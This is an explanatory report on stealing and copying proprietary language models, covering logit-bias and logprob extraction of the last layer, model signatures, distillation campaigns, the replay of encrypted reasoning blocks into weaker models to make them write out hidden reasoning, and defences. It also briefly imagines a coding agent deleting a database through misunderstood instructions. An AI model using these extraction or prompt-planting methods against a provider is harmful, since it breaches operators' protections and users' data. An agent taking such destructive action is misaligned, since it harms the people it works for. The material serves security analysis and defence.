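To test the copies, Carlini and colleagues chose the G that best matched each copy to the real layer. The typical error was at most 0.0006 per weight, compared with 0.02 for a random matrix.

### How two options gave away every logit

None of the commercial APIs that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned full logits. OpenAI's API returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens. It also had an option called logit bias, which lets a caller add a number B to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. Customers use it to ban words or to restrict an answer to "yes" or "no".

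Let R be the most likely token after some prompt, and i a token far down the list. The attacker gives i a bias large enough to lift it into the top five, so that the API returns logprobs for both tokens:

y_R = z_R − log S

y_i = z_i + B − log S

Here S is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after the bias. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels S:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

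Suppose the true logits are 8 for R and −4 for i, and the attacker adds 15 to i. If the other tokens are negligible, the API returns logprobs of −3.05 for R and −0.05 for i. Subtracting the second from the first gives −3, and adding back the 15 gives 12, the true gap between the logits. The attacker needs only the gaps, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

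R takes one of the five places, so each query reveals four gaps, and a full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. The attacker needs such a list for more than h prompts, but can reduce the number of queries in two ways. If they want only the width, the logits of slightly more than h tokens are enough. They can also give one token such a large bias that the model writes it repeatedly, and give four others a smaller bias. Each repetition lengthens the text and so acts as a new prompt, for which the API returns new logprobs.

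Carlini and colleagues also designed attacks for more restrictive APIs. Suppose the API returns only the top token's logprob, and the only bias it accepts is −1. Lowering an unlikely token by 1 frees a little probability, and the top token gets a share of it. If the top token's logprob goes from y to y′, the lowered token's original probability was

p = (1 − e^(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e)

A token with a probability of 1 per cent raises the top token's probability by only about 0.6 per cent in relative terms, so this attack is much less precise.

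An attacker can recover logits even from an API that returns no logprobs, if it accepts a logit bias. With random sampling turned off, the model outputs the most likely token, R. The attacker uses binary search to find the smallest bias on token i that makes it replace R, and that bias equals the gap between their logits. A faster version biases up to 300 tokens at once, so each response shows that one token's biased logit is higher than all the others.

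| What the API returns | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five logprobs | Compare with a reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| One logprob | Lower one token by 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Text only | Binary search, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Text only | Search over many tokens at once | 18.0 | 3.7 |

Removing logprobs while keeping logit bias therefore multiplies the number of queries by about 15 and slightly reduces precision. The text-only attack can't get much faster. An answer that is one of 300 tokens carries at most 8.2 bits, and determining a logit to 18 binary places within a range of 100 takes about 25 bits, so the attack needs at least about three queries per logit.

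### What the attack cost

Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five OpenAI models in early 2024. OpenAI confirmed that they had found the correct width for all five, but asked them not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 Turbo models. To protect the weights, the researchers extracted the full last layer only from the two oldest models and estimated the cost of extracting it from the others.

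| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The second group, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, did publish an estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 full lists of token probabilities from the model. OpenAI's API sometimes gave slightly different probabilities for the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. To tell the variants apart, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased and used the difference between their log-probabilities as an identifier.

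The singular values dropped somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650. Finlayson and colleagues nevertheless guessed that the width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted responses can only make a model look wider. The argument about corrupted responses is sound, but the one about powers of two is weak, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and some of Meta's LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. They inferred from a width of 4,096 that the model probably uses about 7 billion parameters per token, as open models of that width do. It could have many more in total if it uses only some of them at a time.

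### What a thief can do with one layer

For a model with 7 billion parameters, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, W contains about 410 million numbers, or 6 per cent of the parameters. In Llama 3 70B, it's about 1.5 per cent. A thief can't run the model with this layer alone, because the earlier layers compute the hidden vectors it takes as input. Those layers include non-linear steps, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them.

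A competitor may find the width more useful than the layer, because the width gives a rough idea of the model's size and therefore of what the model costs to run. But the width is a modest trade secret, and many developers publish it.

The attack also reduces the number of queries that other attacks need. Someone who has h independent full responses can work out the rest of any later one from h of its values, just as the cat and dog logits determined the other two in the toy case. For a model with a width of 4,096, that takes about 1,000 queries per full response instead of 25,000. Collecting the first h responses takes many queries, but one person can publish them for everyone else. Attackers who recover hidden prompts from full lists of probabilities would benefit most.

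Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of stealing the layer, and Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits of openness outweighed the harm. They are probably right about the layer itself. For an operator, it is more worrying that both API options had good uses and neither looked dangerous until someone combined them.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to remove logit bias. In 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. But customers would lose a way to block unwanted words and control the format of an answer, and some researchers would lose a way to imitate fine-tuning.

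As a compromise, Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, found that this leaks information too. An attacker can ask for the most likely token, ban it and repeat until they have ranked every token by probability. Tokens with similar rows in W tend to move up and down this ranking together. Under some simplifying assumptions, an attacker with enough rankings can use these correlations to find the model's width and approximately reconstruct W.

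The attack worked fairly well on Pythia 70M, but the copy was coarse. The attacker needed the ranking of about the top 16,000 tokens to make a copy closer to the real layer than the last layer of a sibling model trained on slightly different data. OpenAI's logit bias accepted at most 300 tokens per request. A ban list with the same limit would reveal only the top 301, so a short ban list still looks safe against this attack.

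An API could also let callers use logit bias or logprobs, but not both in the same request. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this makes the attack about ten times more expensive. At that rate, extracting babbage's last layer would still cost only about $120.

Adding enough noise to the logits would also stop the attack, but it would make the answers less useful. The noise has to be the same each time a caller repeats a prompt, or the caller could average it away. Operators can't rely on the rounding errors from storing weights at lower precision to stop the attack. When Carlini and colleagues stored Llama 7B's weights with 8 or 4 bits, they still found the model's width with the same number of queries.

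An operator can also make the model look wider than it is by adding columns to W at right angles to the real ones and multiplying the new columns by random numbers too small to affect the text. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. This hides the true width with little extra computation, but the real directions are still among the 1,024 that the attacker finds.

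Limiting how many biased queries a caller can make for each prompt is difficult. The limit must not depend on the model's width, or it would reveal that width, and the server has to track queries across all users because an attacker can open several accounts.

The most thorough defence is to use a model without the bottleneck between a narrow hidden vector and a large vocabulary. For example, a model that reads and writes single bytes has only about 256 possible outputs, fewer than its hidden width, so its logits span the whole output space. But this requires the operator to train a new model.

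### What OpenAI and Google return now

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs it returned. That blocked the reference-token method but not the text-only one. Google also changed its API, though Carlini and colleagues don't describe how.

In late 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat API, still lists both options. Callers can set a bias from −100 to 100 and request logprobs for up to 20 tokens at each position. However, the page warns that support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. According to posts in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, requests for logprobs from GPT-5 series models typically fail with a message that reasoning models don't support them, although one developer did get logprobs from GPT-5.1. In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for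 gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini had to stop using logprobs and asked for another way to measure the model's confidence.

Google added logprobs to Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). Customers have since reported that newer models don't return them. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no logprobs, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). Another customer reported that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly begun to fail, and a reply added that 2.5 had stopped working too (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). These are individual tests, and they conflict on Gemini 2.5. A third post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen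 "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that Google's newer Interactions API has no setting for logprobs.

Both companies have offered logprobs for some models, but customers often can't get them from the newest ones. Other large providers seem to have been stricter for longer. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access, but they overlooked Google's announcement three months earlier.

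Finlayson and colleagues (2026) presume that providers withdrew logprobs to prevent parameter stealing and prompt recovery, which may be part of the reason. But Google introduced logprobs for Gemini more than a year after it learned of the attack on the last layer, so the attack alone probably doesn't explain why newer Gemini models lack them.

### Identifying a model from its outputs

Logprobs also let customers check which model is answering. The subspace that contains a model's responses is almost certainly unique to that model, so one full list of logits is enough to identify the model. In 2024 Finlayson and colleagues tested this on training checkpoints of Pythia 70M. A list of logits from one checkpoint fitted that checkpoint's subspace, but not the subspaces of the checkpoints just before and after it.

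A customer who has mapped a model's subspace can therefore check later whether the provider has changed the model:

| What the customer sees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same subspace | No update |
| New logits, same subspace | A new hidden prompt, or retraining that left the last layer alone |
| A limited change to the subspace | Fine-tuning with LoRA, a cheap method that makes restricted changes to the weights |
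| A new subspace | Full fine-tuning |

An auditor could use the same test to catch a company that sells access to an open model whose licence forbids it. A match would be strong evidence that the company is using that model, but even slight fine-tuning changes the subspace, so a mismatch would prove little.

A subspace is easy to forge, because anyone who has extracted it can make up new logits that lie in it. The 2025 paper describes a signature that is harder to fake. Just before the last layer, nearly all language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length. Vectors of a fixed length form a sphere, which the last layer stretches into an ellipsoid that serves as the signature. Someone who knows the ellipsoid can check a list of logprobs by reversing the stretch and testing whether the result has the right length. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on outputs from four open models,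 and the model that produced an output always fit it best, by several orders of magnitude.

To forge this signature with known methods, an attacker has to determine h(h + 3)/2 coefficients and needs about one full list for each. For a width h of 4,096, that is 8.4 million lists, whereas finding the subspace takes about 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies it by 64. They estimate that the computation would take thousands of years for the largest of these models, but they extrapolated from widths of at most 256 and can't rule out a faster method.

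One proposal is for providers to give their ellipsoids to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the logprobs. But a genuine signature shows only that the model produced each list of logprobs, so a dishonest user could combine lists from different answers. Users would also need to have saved the logprobs, which few APIs now return.

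The 2026 paper gets around this with a signature that uses only the order of the tokens. In a small example with seven tokens and a width of three, only 352 of the 5,040 possible orders can occur. In a real model the share is tiny, so an order that one model produces is almost certainly impossible for any other. Finlayson and colleagues prove that finding a different matrix that produces a given set of orders is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case, though some cases might still be easy.

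They recommend returning the order of the top h tokens, which is enough to identify the model but too little to reconstruct its last layer well. This would make responses very long. In the one ranking they tested, they needed the order of the top 2,481 tokens to distinguish Olmo 3 8B, an open model with a width of 4,096, from its instruction-tuned version. OpenAI's API returns at most the top 20.

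## Copying a model's abilities from its answers and reasoning

A rival who wants a chatbot that writes good code can train their own by distillation, which requires only the original model's answers, not its last layer or any of its exact parameters.

### What a student learns from each kind of response

Take again the classifier that gave a photograph 66 per cent for cat, 24 for fox and 10 for dog. If a student receives only the hard label, training reduces this loss, in which q_cat is the probability that the student itself gives to cat:

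loss = −log q_cat

If the API also returns the scores, training can reduce a different loss:

loss = −(0.66 log q_cat + 0.24 log q_fox + 0.10 log q_dog)

This is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so the student also learns that the animal looks a bit like a fox. It learns more from each picture and needs fewer of them.

A student language model learns in the same way, one token at a time. With all the teacher's probabilities, the loss has a term for every token in the vocabulary. With text alone, it has a term only for the token that appeared. But services usually draw that token at random from the teacher's probabilities, so a token with a probability of 24 per cent appears in about 24 per cent of the answers. Over many answers, the loss from text averages out to

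average of −log q_y = −(p_1 log q_1 + p_2 log q_2 + … + p_k log q_k)

where y is the token that appeared, and p_i and q_i are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token i. The right-hand side is exactly the loss that uses full probabilities. Text therefore pulls the student toward the same target, only with more noise, and a copier can reduce the noise by collecting more text. If the service always chooses the most likely token, the student learns just the teacher's preferred answers, but those are usually the ones the copier wants.

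A student model can learn more from a reasoning trace than from a short answer. If it is trained only on the answer to a maths problem, it can memorise that answer and still fail the next problem. A 2,000-token trace can also include the method the teacher model tried first, an error it corrected and how it checked the result, and the student is trained to predict every token.

A copier can also use the teacher as a grader. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests in which the Chinese company DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a rubric. A copier can use such grades for reinforcement learning, in which a student model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each grade can be a single number, which is about the smallest useful response an API can give.

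The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, describes another method that requires only the teacher's answers. The copier trains a separate network to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, then trains the student until the network can't tell them apart.

Even a minimal response contains the answer, so trimming it doesn't stop someone from copying the model's abilities. An operator can still withhold the reasoning, and most of the effort in 2026 went into doing that.

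### Exact reasoning compared with summaries

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported an internal study of how much its models' exact reasoning traces help someone copy their abilities. The company was concerned that a student model trained on harmless coding and defensive security work might also pick up skills useful for attacks. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. In the baseline runs, the student learned from what customers normally see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's tool use. OpenAI then measured how much more cyber ability a student gained from the exact traces.

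OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a student model to imitate recorded text, the student trained on exact traces usually did better than the one trained on summaries. After further training, it did better only when it could use the largest amount of computation that OpenAI tested. With less computation, the student trained on summaries did better.

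Press accounts differ on that second stage. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the further training as reinforcement learning and reports that the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets", but doesn't mention which students did better at lower ones. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, a critical blog post by O’Shei (2026), overstates the result by reporting without qualification that the students with exact traces did better after both kinds of training.

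OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber skills. That seems fair for a copier who only fine-tunes the student, or who can let it compute for a long time on each problem. For other copiers, the study gives little reason to think that hiding exact traces helps. This may be because reinforcement learning lets a student develop its own reasoning by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the borrowed reasoning matters less. But this is far from settled. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* points out that published comparisons of distillation and reinforcement learning conflict, which makes it hard to say how much stolen traces help the student.

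The baseline also included summaries, so the comparison can't show how much the summaries themselves reveal, which may be quite a lot. Researchers have trained a model to write a plausible full trace from an answer and its summary. They used it to reconstruct traces for GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, and trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on them. Qwen solved 77.6 per cent of the problems in a maths test, compared with 56.8 per cent when they trained it on the answers and summaries directly, so a reconstructed trace can evidently be useful without matching the real one.

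### Why customers held the hidden reasoning

A model working through a long task needs its earlier reasoning. For example, if a coding assistant's reasoning shows that a file is dangerous to change, that reasoning should still be available ten steps later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google preferred not to store the reasoning between requests, so they sent it to the customer as an encrypted block, which the customer's program kept and returned with each new request.

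In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues disclosed a flaw in this design in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. The encryption was meant to keep the reasoning secret and let the server reject altered blocks, but a valid block also worked outside its original conversation. It worked when a different customer submitted it, and often when that customer submitted it to a different model from the same company. The researchers inferred that each provider was using the same key for every block. Green had shown earlier in 2026 that blocks could move between conversations.

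The ability to move an encrypted block of reasoning between models mattered most. Providers had trained their best models heavily to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, but some of the cheaper models had less of this training. Panfilov's group gave a strong model's block to a weaker one and got it to write out the contents. They didn't need to break the encryption, because the provider's server decrypted the block before the weaker model read it.

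The original reasoning was not available to check the recovered text against, so the test compared their lengths. On 120 programming problems, the recovered text usually had about as many tokens as the API reported for the hidden reasoning. The similar lengths are good evidence that little was missing, but they can't show that every word was right.

Portable blocks had legitimate uses. A customer could switch to a cheaper model halfway through a task without losing the reasoning so far, or edit an old conversation and continue. But the providers could have restricted portability more. Reasoning from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 didn't work in any of the other Claude models that Panfilov and colleagues tested.

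An encrypted trace counts as the same amount of leakage as a readable one if the recipient can get the provider to decrypt it. A stricter design would keep the trace on the server and give the customer a reference number, but the provider would need more storage.

### Passwords in published logs

The flaw also exposed customers' data to other customers. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with coding assistants, including encrypted blocks that nobody expected a stranger to read. Panfilov and colleagues collected 315,320 blocks from public repositories and recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, or about one item for every 574 blocks. The items from genuine user sessions included 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

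Some of the personal information had never appeared in what the user typed, because the service had added it from the model's stored memory of that user. Other users had cleaned their logs before publishing them, but they couldn't remove a password from text they couldn't read. Hiding the reasoning therefore made this leak harder for victims to notice.

The researchers also report that unreadable reasoning sometimes contained hazardous information even though the model refused the request in its visible answer. They add that an attacker could hide instructions in a block of this reasoning and plant it in someone else's session, where the victim could not inspect it.

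### Tying a block to its conversation

The main remedy is to make each block useless anywhere else. The encryption that providers used can attach a tag, a short number that the server computes from the block and a secret key. The server can include the context in that calculation:

tag = F(key, block, conversation, user, model)

When the block comes back, the server recomputes the tag for the current conversation, user and model, and rejects the block if the tags don't match. Panfilov and colleagues note that providers could have restricted decryption to the same conversation and model from the start. The drawback is that honest customers lose the reasoning when they change models.

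The providers acted quickly. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the researchers could no longer run the same attacks after the providers acknowledged the report. OpenAI stopped customers from replaying one another's blocks, tightened the separation between its model families, and began withholding output that appeared to contain hidden reasoning. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who referred more cautiously to "short-term mitigations".

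The security company Xint found that, even after OpenAI's August fixes, hidden reasoning could leak through compaction, a feature that compresses a long conversation into another encrypted item. OpenAI fixed this on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. The episode suggests that a provider has to check every feature that lets a model read hidden reasoning, because any of them could leak it.

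O'Shei describes further safeguards that OpenAI had added by November. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API now drops the reasoning that followed it. Classifiers also look for leaked reasoning in the requests that the model sends to outside tools. OpenAI tested the new safeguards with automated attackers, built on six different models, that adapted to the responses they got.

| Reasoning under attack | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
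|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If someone copying the model sent 16,000 requests, and each succeeded at the average rate for earlier reasoning, they would collect 8,640 traces at the old rate. At the new rate they would collect 32, which is far too few to train much. But OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and it changed the model and the safeguards together. The tests also cover only the attacks that OpenAI's automated attackers came up with, and Xint found a gap in the earlier fixes within weeks.

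### The campaigns that companies reported

Anthropic made the most detailed accusations in February 2026, saying that three Chinese companies had broken its terms of service by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

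Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the campaign's timing with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check the logs behind these claims.

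In a second report in September, Anthropic described seven campaigns that it attributed to laboratories in China. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of saving encrypted reasoning and getting Claude to turn it back into text in new sessions, which is close to what Panfilov's group did.

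OpenAI followed with its own disclosure on 30 September, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort to extract hidden reasoning that began in early July. On 24 and 25 July, the company saw 16,000 requests that fitted the pattern, from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI then found related activity across more than 15,000 users, which it says it had fully stopped by 28 July. OpenAI didn't say how many of these attempts succeeded.

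OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people associated with Moonshot, but said it didn't know whether everyone involved belonged to a single group. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI cited no technical evidence and declined "for security reasons" when his publication asked for more.

The published figures give a rough idea of how much each account did:

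| Reported activity | Requests | Accounts or users | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February, three companies | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Anthropic, September, Moonshot over ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |
| OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | over 4,000 | about 4 |

OpenAI counted only the requests that matched its pattern, so those users may have sent many others. Still, fifty-six requests in ten days is fewer than many ordinary customers send, so a limit on each account's queries would hardly have slowed these campaigns.

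### An advisory with impossible dates

The US government's accusations are broader. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and say the Chinese government probably knew. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' model development rather than a supplement to it.

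Parts of the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Yet the list includes Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025, Grok 4 from July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 from August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late September. None of these existed when DeepSeek trained the original V3 and R1, and the last three came out after the period the agencies give.

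DeepSeek later released updated versions of both models, and the agencies may have meant those. That would explain some of the entries, but GPT-5 still wasn't available by mid-2025. The Moonshot list has a different problem because it includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation under such a licence as authorised. These mistakes suggest that the lists were compiled carelessly, which is a reason to hesitate before relying on any single entry, but they don't show that the accusations are false.

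China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory on 9 September, saying that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Moonshot had denied in July making its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

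Outside evidence about Kimi K3 is suggestive but inconclusive. Panfilov's group gave several open models the first few words of a proprietary model's hidden reasoning and had them continue it. On some questions, Kimi K3 wrote text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no similarity of this kind to Claude. The Indian Express quotes the researchers as cautioning that the work "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi K3 might, for example, have learned the style from Claude transcripts that other people had posted online.

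There is a similar dispute about DeepSeek's R1. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models and obtain their outputs. Interconnects' *RL backlog* disputes the narrower claim that DeepSeek trained R1 on the reasoning of OpenAI's o1. Both accounts could be true, since a company can use the answers of a rival's model without seeing the model's reasoning.

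### Distillation as ordinary practice

The American companies in this dispute object to a competitor copying their models without permission and through false accounts, but nobody involved thinks distillation itself is wrong. Anthropic calls it legitimate, and OpenAI has sold it as a service within its API. Persuasion's *How DeepSeek Rewrote the Rules of AI* recounts that Bucilua and colleagues demonstrated distillation in 2006 and that Hinton's later work made it a standard tool.

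Critics see this distinction as self-serving. In a Chinese academic commentary, Fudan University (2026) refers to "so-called" adversarial distillation and describes the method as widely accepted in the industry. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has also defended the method as important to open-source AI and warned that restrictions would put the United States at a disadvantage.

The law doesn't clearly support the American companies either. It's unclear whether anyone owns the copyright in a model's output, and courts have hardly tested whether an AI company can enforce its terms of service abroad. Persuasion adds that OpenAI has defended its own training on newspaper articles as fair use, which could weaken a case against someone who trains on OpenAI's answers.

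Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into ordinary industry. Its report, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, states that the practice is not illegal and is common elsewhere, but that it can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. But a developer can pay for an expensive model's answers once, then run a cheap student model with the particular skills it wants.

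The strongest objection to unauthorised copying is about safety more than property. A student model trained on Claude's answers about software may become good at finding vulnerabilities without learning when to refuse. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum make this argument, and OpenAI designed its study around it. The argument applies to any student model whose developer adds no safeguards, even if the teacher model's owner gave permission.

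### Altering answers to spoil the copy

A provider that can't withhold its model's answers can try to make them less useful for training other models. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise doing this for users suspected of copying the model.

*Antidistillation sampling*, a method from 2025, does this while the model is choosing its words. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes changing the probability of each token i so that

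P(token i) ∝ exp(z_i / τ + λ d_i)

Here z_i is the teacher's logit and τ is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the text is. The new term, d_i, estimates how much training on that token would harm a student, and λ controls how much weight that estimate gets. Suppose the teacher is about equally likely to write "so x = 4" and "hence x = 4". The method picks whichever is worse for a student, and a reader doesn't notice the difference. A larger λ harms the student more, but it also makes the teacher's own reasoning worse by pushing it toward words it would not otherwise produce.

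*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes ways to alter a reasoning trace after the model has written it. One uses a second language model to rewrite the trace so that it keeps its meaning but is less useful for training. Another uses an algorithm to search for changes that harm a proxy student model. In the researchers' tests, the changes hindered student models while the answers stayed correct.

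Both methods rely on a guess about the copier's student model, and a change that harms the proxy may not harm a different model. For code and arithmetic, the copier can also check every answer by computer and discard the wrong ones. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that the accused companies evaluate the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. A provider that hides its model's reasoning has no visible trace to alter, so it would have to tamper with the summary or the answer.

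Tampering with answers is risky because a provider can only suspect who is copying. A service might have a million accounts, 1,000 of them belonging to copiers. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the copiers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 990 copiers and 9,990 honest customers, so about ten of every eleven people who receive altered answers would have done nothing wrong. They lose little if the alteration affects only style, but if it makes a program subtly faulty, they may not find out, or be able to complain, until the program fails. If the provider blocks a suspected account instead, the owner knows about it and can appeal.

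### Closing accounts, and who else pays

Providers rely heavily on finding and closing accounts. OpenAI says that it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a typical week and that this kind of copying increased sharply over the summer, according to Asianet Newsable. These figures don't show what share of the copying the company stops. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

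Detection is hard because copiers behave much like customers. According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, Brockman told reporters that OpenAI looks for people who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. A university group that compares chatbots also scores responses, and a company that tests its software may need a lot of synthetic data. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every method on its list has harmless uses.

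A provider therefore learns more by examining groups of accounts than by examining each one alone. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for data analysis with complete reasoning, which looks innocent until hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Anthropic detected accounts allegedly run by DeepSeek partly because they shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. Resellers make such links harder to find by mixing in requests from real customers, which is one reason companies have begun to share information about suspicious accounts with one another.

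CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls current defences against copying insufficient. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that copying will probably remain attractive even if technical measures make it more expensive or the copies worse, and that governments may need broader policies. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had threatened sanctions in July for distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property.

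The defences also burden honest users. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because copiers often used these routes to set up false accounts. Students and small companies now have to prove more before they get access.

Hiding a model's reasoning to stop copiers also makes the model harder for customers to supervise. O'Shei points out that customers pay for the reasoning tokens they can't see. He admits that written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what a model is doing, but says it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. For example, the reasoning might show that a coding agent is about to delete a database because it has misunderstood its instructions, and a summary may leave that out.

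## How knowing the weights helps an attacker fool a model

A spammer may copy a filter solely to fool the original. The weights help because they show which way to change each part of the input.

### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier decides whether a grey X-ray picture of a suitcase, 100 by 100 pixels, shows a knife. Like logistic regression, it multiplies each input, here the brightness of a pixel from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the results and a bias. A score of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73 per cent. A smuggler wants to lower the score without changing any pixel by more than a small amount ε. The best way is to darken every pixel with a positive weight by ε and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each change then lowers the score. If w_1 to w_n are the weights, the total drop is

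ε × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|)

With 10,000 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the score drops by 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 2.0. It falls from 1 to −1, and the probability of a knife falls from 73 to 27 per cent. No pixel's brightness changes by more than about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, a difference people hardly notice.

The smuggler needs the signs of the weights for this, because the effects of brightening and darkening pixels at random mostly cancel out. With weights of equal size, a random pattern typically shifts the score by only 0.02, a hundredth as much as a pattern based on all the correct signs. A pattern with 80 per cent of the signs right still lowers the score by 1.2, which is enough to change the decision.

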